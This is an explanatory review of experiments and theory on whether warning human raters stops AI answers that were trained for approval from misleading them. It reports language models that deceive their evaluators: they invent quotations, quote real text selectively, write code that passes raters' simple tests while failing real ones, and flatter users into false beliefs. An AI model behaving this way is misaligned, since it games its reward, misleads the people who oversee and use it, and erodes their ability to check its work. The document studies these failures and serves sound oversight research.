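# Do warned human raters resist persuasive but wrong AI answers? The experimental evidence

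## Raters, misleading answers and what counts as a warning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their output. Companies that build chatbots use it to shape the length, warmth, caution and, to some extent, accuracy of answers from language models, which are programs that generate text. The people who judge the answers are called raters. Some pick the better of two answers, while others mark a single answer as right or wrong, or click a thumbs-up. Training makes approved answers more common, so errors that raters regularly miss can become more common too.

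Warning the raters seems like an easy remedy. Experiments can test whether it works by measuring how many wrong answers raters still accept when they know that an answer may be an attempt to persuade them.

### How a rating becomes behaviour

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences, usually choices between two answers to the same prompt, and use them to train a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer. In the last step, the language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Raters never see most of these answers, but their habits still affect the finished system through the reward model.

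RLHF favors correct answers only if raters do. Lambert points out that the preferred answer in a comparison is often not correct, since it only had to be clearer, safer or less wrong than the alternative, and sometimes both were wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities. The true reward, R\*, is whether the answer is correct. The human reward is the verdict of an individual rater with limited time. The training reward is the reward model's approximation of that verdict, and it is the only one that RLHF directly raises. If raters can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, they give both the same labels, and a reward model trained on those labels has no basis for scoring them differently. If raters also tend to approve assertive or agreeable answers, the language model can gain reward by becoming more convincing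 while R\* stays the same. Wen and colleagues observed this in practice. After RLHF, raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems.

Researchers had described the problem before anyone measured it this way. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) classes it as fundamental, on the grounds that a reward model learns from approval, and a gap between what people approve and what is good can be exploited. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) argues that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF will train models merely to sound truthful.

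Training no longer relies only on human ratings. Lambert describes RLHF as one of several components, which include a newer method that rewards answers for passing an automatic check, as in mathematics or code. AI models also supply some of the preference labels, though the mix of human and AI labels behind the latest systems is not public. Human raters therefore matter most on questions without an automatic check, where their mistakes are also hardest to catch.

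### Accepting fewer answers and judging them better

A rater can respond to a warning in two different ways, and a simple count of errors does not distinguish between them. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) provide figures that do. They reanalysed more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The table shows what people did when the AI's advice contradicted their own judgement.

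| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is right | 34% | 66% |
| The AI is wrong | 20% | 80% |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as correct, here 20%. The hit rate is the share of right outputs that they accept, here 34%. Discrimination is the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, which shows up as the gap between the two rates. The acceptance threshold is how convincing an output must be before a rater accepts it. A stricter threshold lowers both rates.

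Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics for decisions under noise, puts numbers on the two abilities. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who check AI outputs for errors, and Berger and colleagues build on their work. With H for the hit rate and F for the false positive rate, the standard formulas are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

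c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(50%) is zero. A higher d′ means better discrimination. A positive c means that the person leans towards rejecting. The shares in the table give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, which describes people who were poor at telling good advice from bad and slow to change their minds in either case.

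Suppose a warning makes these people stricter but no more perceptive, and the false positive rate halves to 10%. With d′ fixed at 0.43, the hit rate drops from 34% to about 20%. An experimenter who counted only wrong answers would call this a success, although people would also be rejecting about two-fifths of the correct advice they used to take. Whether the warning is worthwhile depends on how often the system is right. In one of the datasets, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people on their own 51%. Berger and colleagues calculate that taking more advice would have helped there, so a warning that made people warier would have done harm. Overall accuracy can completely hide such a shift. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the same point about AI decision aids, noting that two designs can produce equal accuracy while one of them moves the user's threshold.

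Discrimination matters even more for training than this suggests. Reward models mostly learn from comparisons, and the usual objective depends only on the difference between two scores. Training raises σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the score of the answer the rater chose, r₂ is the score of the other answer, and σ is a function that turns the difference into a probability. A rater who becomes equally suspicious of both answers still chooses the same one, so the reward model learns exactly what it would have learned without the warning. When raters judge answers singly, a stricter threshold does change the labels, but the answers that still pass are the most convincing ones, which are not necessarily the most correct.

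There is some direct evidence that judges go wrong more often because they lack evidence than because they are too trusting. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) examined the mistakes of human judges who had questioned a single AI adviser about a text they could not read. They attributed 74 mistakes to the judge's failure to extract the key evidence from an adviser that was arguing for the wrong answer, often by quoting selectively. Only 14 came from judges who went along with the adviser despite having no plausible evidence. More suspicion could plausibly have prevented those 14, but it is much less clear whether it would have helped with the 74, since a suspicious judge would still not have seen the key passage.

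### What a warning can tell a rater

A warning here means a statement to the rater, before or during the task, that the output may be wrong, one-sided, flattering or deceptive. Different warnings give raters different information. A warning that a system may err gives them a reason to trust it less in general but doesn't indicate where the errors are. A warning that it may flatter them makes its agreement with their own opinion weak evidence, but doesn't help on matters where they have no opinion. If raters learn that someone has instructed the system to persuade, they know that the evidence on the screen was selected because it helps one side. If they learn that an adviser is wrong half of the time, they have a specific error rate to start from. The adviser's choice of side then carries no information, so they have to judge the arguments themselves. How far an ideal rater should discount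 an output in each of these cases is a question for theory.

Real warnings tend to combine these kinds of content. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, showed people a short text before a conversation with a chatbot. The text mentioned honest mistakes, motives other than accuracy, the possibility that someone had prompted the system to manipulate users, and the selective use of information. If such a text works, we can't tell which part of it was responsible.

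Orchinik and Rand used a general warning, which describes what AI systems can do and leaves readers to decide whether the system in front of them is doing it. Some participants in their second study also received a specific warning, which disclosed that "the AI was instructed to persuade you to AGREE" with a named political statement, or to disagree with it. The study found no significant difference between the two, although one would expect the specific warning to be much stronger because it removes the doubt about whether the warning applies.

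Timing also matters, because raters have to remember a notice shown before the task until they reach the persuasive passage, but not one shown beside each answer. Some studies contain statements that are hard to classify. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used a consent form which said that the study required some deception. That might make a careful reader suspicious, but it describes the experiment, not the assistant's advice. Some participants also learned after each conversation whether their answer was correct. This feedback is not a warning, because it gives people evidence about a particular adviser's record and lets them judge for themselves how much to trust it.

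### What three kinds of experiment can show

Some researchers randomise the warning, some give it to everyone, and some give none.

Measuring the effect of a warning requires randomisation. Orchinik and Rand randomly assigned 3,208 Americans to see a warning or not, and every participant then talked to a chatbot instructed to shift their view. The chatbot argued against people's starting position, except where that position was near the middle of the scale, so some of the movement in either group might have happened without any persuasion. That problem affects both groups alike, so the difference between them isolates the warning's effect. The experiment cannot provide a false positive rate, because political attitudes have no correct answers to score against. A smaller shift might come from people who saw through weak arguments or from people who had stopped listening to good ones. Orchinik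 and Rand raise this problem themselves, distinguishing between making people more discerning and making them more sceptical.

When everyone knows that the adviser may be lying, the experiment measures how often judges are still misled. The main example is consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer, correct half the time, to a judge who cannot see the source material. Michael and colleagues designed it as a "worst-case variant" of RLHF. Their 19 participants served as both judges and advisers, so they knew from experience that an adviser might have been assigned to deceive them. The errors that such judges still make are important evidence, since an ordinary warning is unlikely to leave a rater better informed about the adviser's incentives. But without an unwarned group for comparison, we cannot tell whether that knowledge prevented most errors or none.

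Experiments without a warning measure the size of the problem. In the central case, Wen and colleagues do not report warning their raters, who had three minutes to check an answer against a passage or ten minutes to check a program. But these raters were already looking for errors, because that was their job. Those who judged the reading questions earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one. After a practice phase, the researchers dropped 10 of the 45 raters they had hired for that task, in particular those who blindly agreed with the model. An explicit warning would therefore have added less for these raters than for someone asking a chatbot a question.

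Subtracting the error rate of warned judges from that of unwarned raters does not isolate the effect of the warning, even when the questions are similar. Michael and colleagues and Wen and colleagues both took reading questions from the same collection, QuALITY. But the judges in Michael and colleagues' consultancy experiment could not read the story and could question the adviser for as long as they liked, with a small deduction from their score, while Wen and colleagues' raters had the passage in front of them and very little time.

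### Raters, judges and users

The people in these experiments are rarely the people whose ratings train commercial systems. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models, following detailed instructions. A warning would be one more line in a long document. Casper and colleagues note that evaluators are often paid per example, which gives them a reason to cut corners, and checking a suspicious answer takes time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes identical content that received ratings across the entire scale, and argues that people may have no real preference about routine answers. Some ratings may therefore not reflect judgement at all, and warnings can hardly improve those.

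Judges in debate and consultancy experiments work under much better conditions. Michael and colleagues paid their judges by the hour, ranked them on a leaderboard using a scoring rule that rewarded honest probabilities, and showed them the correct answer after every session. The questions were about obscure science fiction stories, so the judges rarely had an opinion beforehand. In 91% of debates, their initial probability was between 45% and 55%. Raters outside the laboratory often do have opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) covers judges who had prior beliefs about COVID-19 and assessed claims about it. When a lone adviser argued for what the judge already believed, accuracy barely rose, from 60.0% to 61.3%. So I would be wary of applying results from neutral judges to people who are hearing arguments for what they already believe.

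Ordinary users are raters too. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward signal. It believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. A user who clicks thumbs-up is judging a reply to their own question, perhaps about their own life, and earns nothing for being accurate. Orchinik and Rand's participants resemble such users more than debate judges do, but they too were taking part in a study. The researchers had also removed everyone who failed an attention check, and ordinary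 users go through no such screening.

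## Theory: how much a warning could help an ideal rater

An ideal rater weighs all the evidence correctly, has no vanity and never gets tired. Real raters will do worse, so the mistakes an ideal rater would still make after a warning set a limit on what warnings can achieve. That limit depends mostly on whether right and wrong answers differ in any way the rater can see.

### What a convincing answer is worth as evidence

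Suppose a rater reads an answer and finds it convincing. Let p be the chance, before she read it, that the answer was right. Let a be the chance that a right answer looks convincing to her, and b the chance that a wrong one does. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

P(right | convincing) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If a system is right 70% of the time, and 90% of its right answers but only 20% of its wrong ones look convincing, a convincing answer has a 91% chance of being right. If training on human approval then makes 90% of the wrong answers look convincing too, that chance falls to 70%, the rater's starting estimate, because looking convincing no longer indicates whether an answer is right.

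An unwarned rater who still believes that b is 20% will be 91% sure of answers that are right only 70% of the time. A warning that corrects her estimate of b will lower her confidence to 70%, but she still can't tell which answers are wrong. If she has to accept or reject each answer, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should still accept them all, since each is more likely to be right than wrong, and her false positive rate won't change. She should reject them only if accepting a wrong answer is more than about 2.3 times as bad as rejecting a right one, and then she would have to reject all the convincing answers, including the right ones.

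Warnings about how often a system errs change p instead. Judges who know that an adviser is wrong half the time start with a 50% probability that its answer is right, and they stay at 50% if a equals b.

To do better, the rater needs evidence for which a and b differ, such as a source she can open or a calculation she can repeat. A warning can help indirectly by making her look for it. An unwarned rater expects a thorough check to overturn her verdict about 9 times in 100, so checking may not seem worth the time, whereas a warned rater expects 30 times in 100. This is probably the best theoretical case for warnings, but it requires that the rater have something to check and enough time to check it.

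### The same drop in errors, with opposite effects on accuracy

This invented example compares how a stricter threshold and better discrimination affect accuracy. A system produces 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right. A judgement is correct if the rater accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwarned raters | 630 (90%) | 180 (60%) | 750 |
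| Stricter threshold only | 574 (82%) | 135 (45%) | 739 |
| Better discrimination | 630 (90%) | 135 (45%) | 795 |

In the second and third rows, raters accept 45 fewer wrong answers. With a stricter threshold, they also reject 56 right answers they used to accept, so they are slightly less accurate than before the warning. Discrimination, measured by d′, is nearly the same in the first two rows (1.03 and 1.04) and rises to 1.41 in the third.

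The stricter threshold produces more correct judgements if fewer than about 65% of the answers are right. With 500 right answers out of 1,000, the same change in acceptance rates would raise the number from 650 to 685. The stricter threshold is also better in the original example if accepting a wrong answer is at least a quarter worse than rejecting a right one, as it easily could be in medicine. A developer who trained only on accepted answers, and could do without the rest, would also get a somewhat cleaner training set, with 81% of the accepted answers right instead of 78%.

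### Why equal suspicion cancels in a comparison

When raters compare two answers, the stricter threshold loses even these uses, since equal suspicion of both leaves the choice unchanged. This follows from the usual model of such choices, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry. With r for an answer's score, it sets

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

If a warned rater takes the same amount d off both scores, every term in the fraction is multiplied by exp(−d), which cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a paper on training language models from preferences without a separate reward model, proves more generally that the scores can all be shifted by any amount that depends only on the prompt without changing the predicted ranking of any number of answers to that prompt. So a warning could make raters far warier of medical questions than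 of cookery questions without changing the data, as long as it lowered the scores of both answers to each question equally.

The same paper also proves that when the language model later learns from the scores, shifting all the scores for a prompt by the same amount does not change which behaviour is optimal. Training favours the answers that score best relative to the alternatives, and a penalty shared by all the answers leaves the differences between their scores unchanged.

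The effect of a discount depends on how raters apply it. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.5 with raters and a misleading one scores 2, so that raters choose the honest answer 38% of the time. If they take one point off both, that share doesn't change. If they halve both scores because they put less weight on how good an answer looks, it rises to 44%. Their choices are then more random, but the misleading answer still wins more often than not, so training still pushes towards it, though less strongly. If they take one point off the misleading answer alone, the honest one wins 62% of the time and training pushes towards the honest answer instead.

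To apply that last discount, raters must know which answer is misleading, or at least recognise a feature that is more common in misleading answers. A warning about flattery might help them do this when one answer praises the user and the other doesn't. But it would also lead them to penalise deserved praise, and the language model could still gain by persuading in ways the warning didn't mention.

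### Manipulation that everyone expects

The calculations so far have treated the answers as fixed, but training changes them in response to how raters judge. Economists call a similar situation signal jamming, in which one party distorts the evidence by which another judges it. In Bengt Holmström's model of career concerns, employers judge a manager's ability from results. The manager works harder to look able, even though the employers allow for this. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some mathematical errors in the model, clarified its assumptions, and found that its results were qualitatively unchanged.

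A stripped-down version takes only a few lines. An observer sees x = q + m, where q is true quality and m is manipulation that she cannot see separately. She expects manipulation of m̂, so she estimates quality as

q̂ = x − m̂ = q + m − m̂

The agent gains w for every point of q̂ and pays a cost C(m), which rises faster and faster. Since the agent cannot influence what the observer already expects, m̂ is fixed from the agent's side, and one more unit of m raises the estimate by one unit. The agent therefore keeps going until the next unit costs as much as it earns:

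C′(m) = w

The observer can solve the same equation, so she sets m̂ equal to m and her estimate is exactly right. Telling her about the manipulation changes m̂ and keeps her from being fooled, but it does not reduce the manipulation, because m̂ does not appear in the agent's condition. An agent who stopped manipulating would do worse, because the observer would still subtract m̂ and underrate the honest result.

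Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, used this logic to explain why managers might sacrifice good investments to raise current earnings even though the stock market sees through the practice. Managers in the model can borrow an amount b from next year's earnings at an increasingly bad rate. They borrow until

c′(b) = [(1 + r) / (1 − π)] × [1 + πα₀ / r]

where c′(b) is what the last borrowed dollar costs next year, r is the discount rate, π is the fraction of their shares that they will sell at the current price, and α₀ is the weight of current earnings in the market's forecasts. With r at 10%, π at one fifth and α₀ at one half, managers give up as much as $2.75 next year for an extra dollar now. A manager with no interest in the current share price would stop at $1.10, which is the efficient level. Stein compares the result to a prisoner's dilemma, since everyone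 would be better off if managers did not inflate earnings and the market did not expect them to.

The argument works only if the manipulation is hidden, an assumption Stein calls crucial. If the observer could see m, she would subtract the actual amount and the agent would gain nothing. The agent must also care about her opinion. In the stock market model, inflation falls to zero when π is zero and managers therefore put no weight on the current price. In the stripped-down version, the incentive would also vanish if the observer ignored x, but then she would learn nothing from it.

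RLHF fits these conditions fairly well, even if the language model plans nothing, because the optimisation algorithm acts as the agent. It adjusts answers against a reward model that developers have usually already trained, so the raters' discount stays fixed while the answers change. Warier raters in the next round would apply a new discount, but the incentive to manipulate would remain. That incentive would be weaker if raters could detect manipulation in individual answers, or if the reward depended on something other than approval, such as passing an automatic check.

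In the simple model, the observer still ends up with a perfect estimate. This is too optimistic, because the model assumes that every agent manipulates by the same predictable amount. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) lets agents differ in their ability to game a measure, as websites differ in how well they optimize for search engines. A high score can then reflect high quality or skilful gaming, and the observer can correct only for the average amount of gaming. The more weight she gives the score, the more agents game it and the less she can learn from it.

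In their illustration, a naive observer gives the score a weight of 1. An observer who understands the gaming, and adjusts her weight until it matches the data it produces, ends up at 0.7. If gaming ability is unrelated to quality, their equations imply that the naive observer's squared error is at least 87% of what it would be if she ignored the score. For the observer who understands the gaming, it is 30%. Understanding the gaming therefore removes most of the damage in this example, but a substantial part remains because the gaming has destroyed information.

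Frankel and Kartik prove that one can do somewhat better by committing in advance to give the score less weight than it seems to deserve. In this example, a weight of 0.6 reduces gaming and lowers the error to about 27%. A rater judging a single answer has no reason to do this, because once she has the answer, she does best to use all the evidence in it. The developer who writes the rating rules could do it, since those rules influence which answers the next system produces.

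*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training method based only on feedback about a system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. In the paper's example, developers training an AI weather reporter can check what it says about temperature, rainfall and wind, but they have no measurement of sunshine. A system that reports its own best guess and a system that reports whatever the evaluators would judge to be true can earn the same rewards throughout training, and differ only later, on questions where the evaluators would be wrong. The theorem does not establish how often the second kind of system would emerge, and a warning that made raters more accurate could still reduce the direct reward for misleading answers.

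### An ideal user who knows that a chatbot may flatter

Flattery, unlike other manipulation, depends on what the listener has just said. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, model it as a biased choice of examples. A user states a hypothesis, and the chatbot generates examples from that hypothesis instead of drawing them from the world. The user, who doesn't know this, treats each example as independent evidence and grows more and more confident in her hypothesis. Batista and Griffiths prove that a population of such users nevertheless makes no progress on average. Each user draws her hypothesis from her own beliefs, so the examples turn up exactly as often as those beliefs predict and leave the average belief unchanged.

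Their proof concerns users who are unaware of the bias, but it extends easily to a user who knows about it. If the examples depend only on what she said, they are equally likely whether she is right or wrong. This is the case a = b again, so she should ignore them. She would then avoid the false confidence but be no closer to the truth.

Batista and Griffiths also ran an experiment in which 557 people tried to guess the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6 after seeing further sequences from a chatbot. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". When the chatbot showed random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule. When it ran on GPT-5.1 without special instructions about which sequences to show, only 5.9% did, and their confidence rose by 5.4 points on a 100-point scale. Results were similar for a version told to confirm people's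 guesses using only sequences that fit the true rule: 8.4% found the rule, and confidence rose by 9.5 points. A warning might have prevented the rise in confidence, but people needed to see different numbers to find the rule, and about 70% failed even with random ones.

Pure flattery is in a sense the easy case, because an informed user can ignore all of it. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a chatbot that flatters only some of the time. The conversation is about a yes-or-no question, for instance whether vaccines are safe, and the true answer is yes. The user starts at 50%, and each round has four steps:

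1. The user voices an opinion, which the simulation draws at random according to her current belief.
2. The chatbot looks at two new facts, each of which points towards the truth with probability 3/5.
3. With probability π it flatters, which means that it makes whichever claim will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, true or invented. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
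4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of eleven values of π and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer. They call this outcome a catastrophic delusional spiral.

They began with a naive user, who reasons perfectly but assumes that the chatbot is impartial. When the chatbot was impartial, she almost never spiralled. She spiralled significantly more often with π at only 0.1, and in half of all conversations with π at 1. When π is 1, the chatbot's replies contain no information about the truth, so she becomes certain of one answer or the other depending on which opinion she voices first.

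The informed user knows how the chatbot flatters but not how often. She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely and learns about π and the question together. If the chatbot agrees with her more than the facts plausibly would, she concludes that it is a flatterer and gives its claims less weight. This made spirals much rarer at every level of flattery. They remained significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, and became less frequent from 0.6 upwards, where she could quickly detect the flattery. When the chatbot flattered heavily, she avoided the false belief but learned little about the truth, ending up close to the 50% she had started from.

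The informed user's remaining risk is small because, under the assumptions of the simulation, she has a correct picture of how the chatbot works. When the true answer is yes, her odds on "no" start at 1 and their expected value stays at 1, however the chatbot behaves. The chance that those odds ever reach 99, which would make her 99% sure of the false answer, is therefore at most about 1%, averaged over all the values of π that she considered possible. This limit doesn't apply to the naive user, because her picture of the chatbot is wrong. Chandra and colleagues accept that informing users can reduce the danger to a small increase in some cases, but point out that with a billion users even 0.1% is a million people.

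In theory, a warning can prevent most of these spirals. But the informed user knew far more than a typical warning contains, including exactly how the chatbot chose its claims and how reliable the underlying facts were. She also kept perfect track of 100 rounds of evidence. Chandra and colleagues mention Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, whose conversations with chatbots had led them into delusions. Both men came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering them, and both kept spiralling. Two cases cannot show how common that is. Later sections cover experiments that measured the effect of warning people about sycophancy.

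The researchers also tested a chatbot that errs without flattering. With probability π it makes a random claim, whatever the user has said. This led naive users into some spirals, but fewer than flattery did at every π above zero. Agreement therefore harms naive users more than false statements alone would, because each flattering reply makes a user more likely to voice the same opinion again and receive another such reply. Informed users also generally did better with the random chatbot, except when π was 0.8 or more. They can detect frequent flattery more easily because it follows their own opinions, whereas frequent random errors leave no such pattern.

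Finally, Chandra and colleagues barred the flatterer from inventing anything, so it could only choose which of the two true facts to mention. Naive users spiralled less often than before, though still more often than with an impartial chatbot. Informed users again did better than naive ones, but their rate of spiralling was significantly above the baseline for every π from 0.2 upwards, and the truthful flatterer misled them more than the one that made things up. The researchers suspect that selective truths are harder to detect statistically than inventions. If so, eliminating a chatbot's false statements but not its flattery would make a warning about flattery less useful.

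Chandra and colleagues compare their result to Bayesian persuasion, a theory that Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. In its standard example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor must report findings truthfully but can choose how to investigate, and picks a test that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. In the formula from the start of this section, p is 0.3, a is 1 and b is 3/7, so an incriminating result makes guilt exactly 50% likely and the judge convicts. She convicts 60% of defendants, half of whom are innocent, even though she knows how the prosecutor designed the test. A warning about the prosecutor's motives would not help her, because she has already allowed for them, but a different test might.

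## Studies of answers trained to win human approval

Training that rewards whatever raters approve can make wrong answers look as convincing as right ones, and theory suggests that a general warning will then do little. Wen and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether training makes wrong answers this convincing. They trained language models to win approval, then paid 35 readers and 10 programmers to judge outputs from before and after the training.

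### Training for approval

The reading task used passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from the QuALITY collection. Each question came with two answers, the correct one and the wrong one that had tempted the most people. The language model had to choose one and argue for it. The programming task used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

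The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each using a different reward model. One reward model learned from the verdicts people gave on answers with arguments in Khan and colleagues' experiments. The other learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their prompt and choose the better one.

The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they designed a reward that imitated the raters. In a pilot study, raters had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for programs that passed the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as one rater's verdicts did with another's (0.63), and more closely than actual correctness did (0.49).

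The raters then judged outputs for 250 questions from each task, giving their confidence on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%. A rating above 50% counted as accepting the output.

| Source of the training reward | Rise in approval | Incorrect verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: verdicts on similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
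| Reading: Chatbot Arena choices | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming: two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved. The last column compares answers from before and after training, using only questions that the model got wrong both times.

On the reading task, raters became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, as well as less cautious. Because roughly half of the reading model's answers were right, the hit rate (the share of right answers accepted) minus the false positive rate (the share of wrong answers accepted) is roughly one minus twice the error rate. Training with the Chatbot Arena reward shrank this gap from about 18 percentage points to about 4, so stricter raters would have rejected right and wrong answers in nearly equal proportion. Training with the other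 reward moved the gap from about 14 points to minus 17, so raters accepted wrong answers more often than right ones.

Carelessness doesn't explain the change. Readers used their full three minutes on both kinds of output. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. Error rates rose for most participants, not just a gullible few: 71% and 76% of the readers in the two setups and 90% of the programmers. With only ten programmers, that last result was barely significant (p = 0.049).

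In another test, on 160 of the questions, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead of for winning approval. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the approval reward. On the reading task, the arguments were generally unconvincing and left many raters unsure, since the model was not rewarded for explaining its answers well. The growth in persuasiveness therefore came largely from the approval reward rather than from further training in general.

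### How the outputs misled people

The researchers used raters' explanations of their verdicts to work out what had convinced them. On the reading task, the model had invented evidence even before training, but this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and training made it plausible. For a question about redirecting money to open-access journals, the trained model produced what looked like quotations from the passage, full of figures on economic benefits. The rater responded, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." In other cases, the trained model picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer.

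The trained model also contradicted itself less. The earlier version sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which raters noticed. After training, the model defended the same answer throughout, and its faulty steps were part of reasoning that looked sound.

The trained model's programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Raters who couldn't follow the code relied on running their own tests, which were the kind that training had prepared the model's programs to pass. In one example, the program written before training passed 58.3% of the problem's official tests, and the one written after passed only 26.8%. Raters could easily find the error in the first program, but the second passed every test they wrote. Raters also tended to look first for code that would crash in unusual cases, for instance by reading past the end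 of a list, and the trained model wrote less code of this kind.

These details suggest that a useful warning would have had to describe the model's specific tactics. Programmers told that the model had learned to pass simple tests would have had a reason to write harder ones. A warning about invented quotations might have led readers to search the passage for the quoted words, which is much quicker than reading all of it. That check would not have exposed the selective use of real quotations.

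### What the raters knew

The paper includes screenshots of both rating screens, and neither contains a warning. Readers saw the question, the two answers, the model's argument, the passage and a box for their reasons. Programmers saw the problem, the code and a panel for running tests. Wen and colleagues do not reproduce the instructions they gave the raters, who may have heard something about errors during the practice phase, when each judged ten outputs. The raters did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

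The pay rewarded accuracy but gave raters no particular reason to be strict, since a reader earned the same for rejecting a wrong answer as for accepting a right one. A programmer who gave a verdict with full confidence earned $9 if it was correct and $1 if it was incorrect, while choosing "unsure" earned $2. Someone with no idea could therefore expect $5 on average from a confident guess. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage noncommittal answers, and they caution against reading the confidence ratings as true probabilities.

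After the model was trained to win human approval, people who were already looking for errors still accepted about two-thirds of its wrong reading answers. A general warning would have added little to what they knew, but a specific one could have told them which outputs came from the trained model. Wen and colleagues did not randomise a warning, so the experiment does not show how raters would have used that information.

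Even if warned, the raters would also have had little time for extra checks. Readers had three minutes for a passage of 5,000 tokens, which takes perhaps 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Programmers were already using more than nine of their ten minutes. A warning could have changed what the raters checked, but it could hardly have made them check more.

An automatic detector could in principle attach a warning to each misleading answer. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input. An earlier version had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but the probe did little better than guessing on the outputs of the approval-trained models.

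### Does ordinary training produce such answers?

Wen and colleagues wrote that misleading behaviour emerged from "standard, innocuous practices". Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and concluded that major bugs may account for much of the result.

During training on the reading task, the code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens before showing it to the language model. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the passage at all, so it could not check the arguments it scored, and an invented quotation could score as high as a real one. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, each trained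 model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, so the models were in effect guessing and then defending the guess.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, which is based on human preferences between chatbot answers. They gave the full passage to both the language model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts, and had the language model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%, no better than chance.

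Because this rerun changed several things at once, Chandna and colleagues also tested the new model and prompts with the shortened passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but the pattern seen with the original code, in which reward rose while accuracy fell, did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the model could not learn to be right, but it was not enough on its own to reproduce that pattern. Chandna and colleagues attribute the pattern entirely to the missing information, which is a stronger claim than this check supports.

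They also did not repeat the human study. Their rerun measures how often the model is right, but the false positive rate depends on how convincing the model is when it is wrong, and that rate can rise along with accuracy. Even if it did, higher accuracy would leave fewer wrong answers for raters to accept. In the original experiment with Chatbot Arena preferences, wrong answers that raters accepted rose from about 22% of all answers to about 35%. If accuracy had reached 72% and raters had still accepted 70% of the wrong answers, that share would have been about 20%.

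The programming task had milder problems. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this task and said they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect there.

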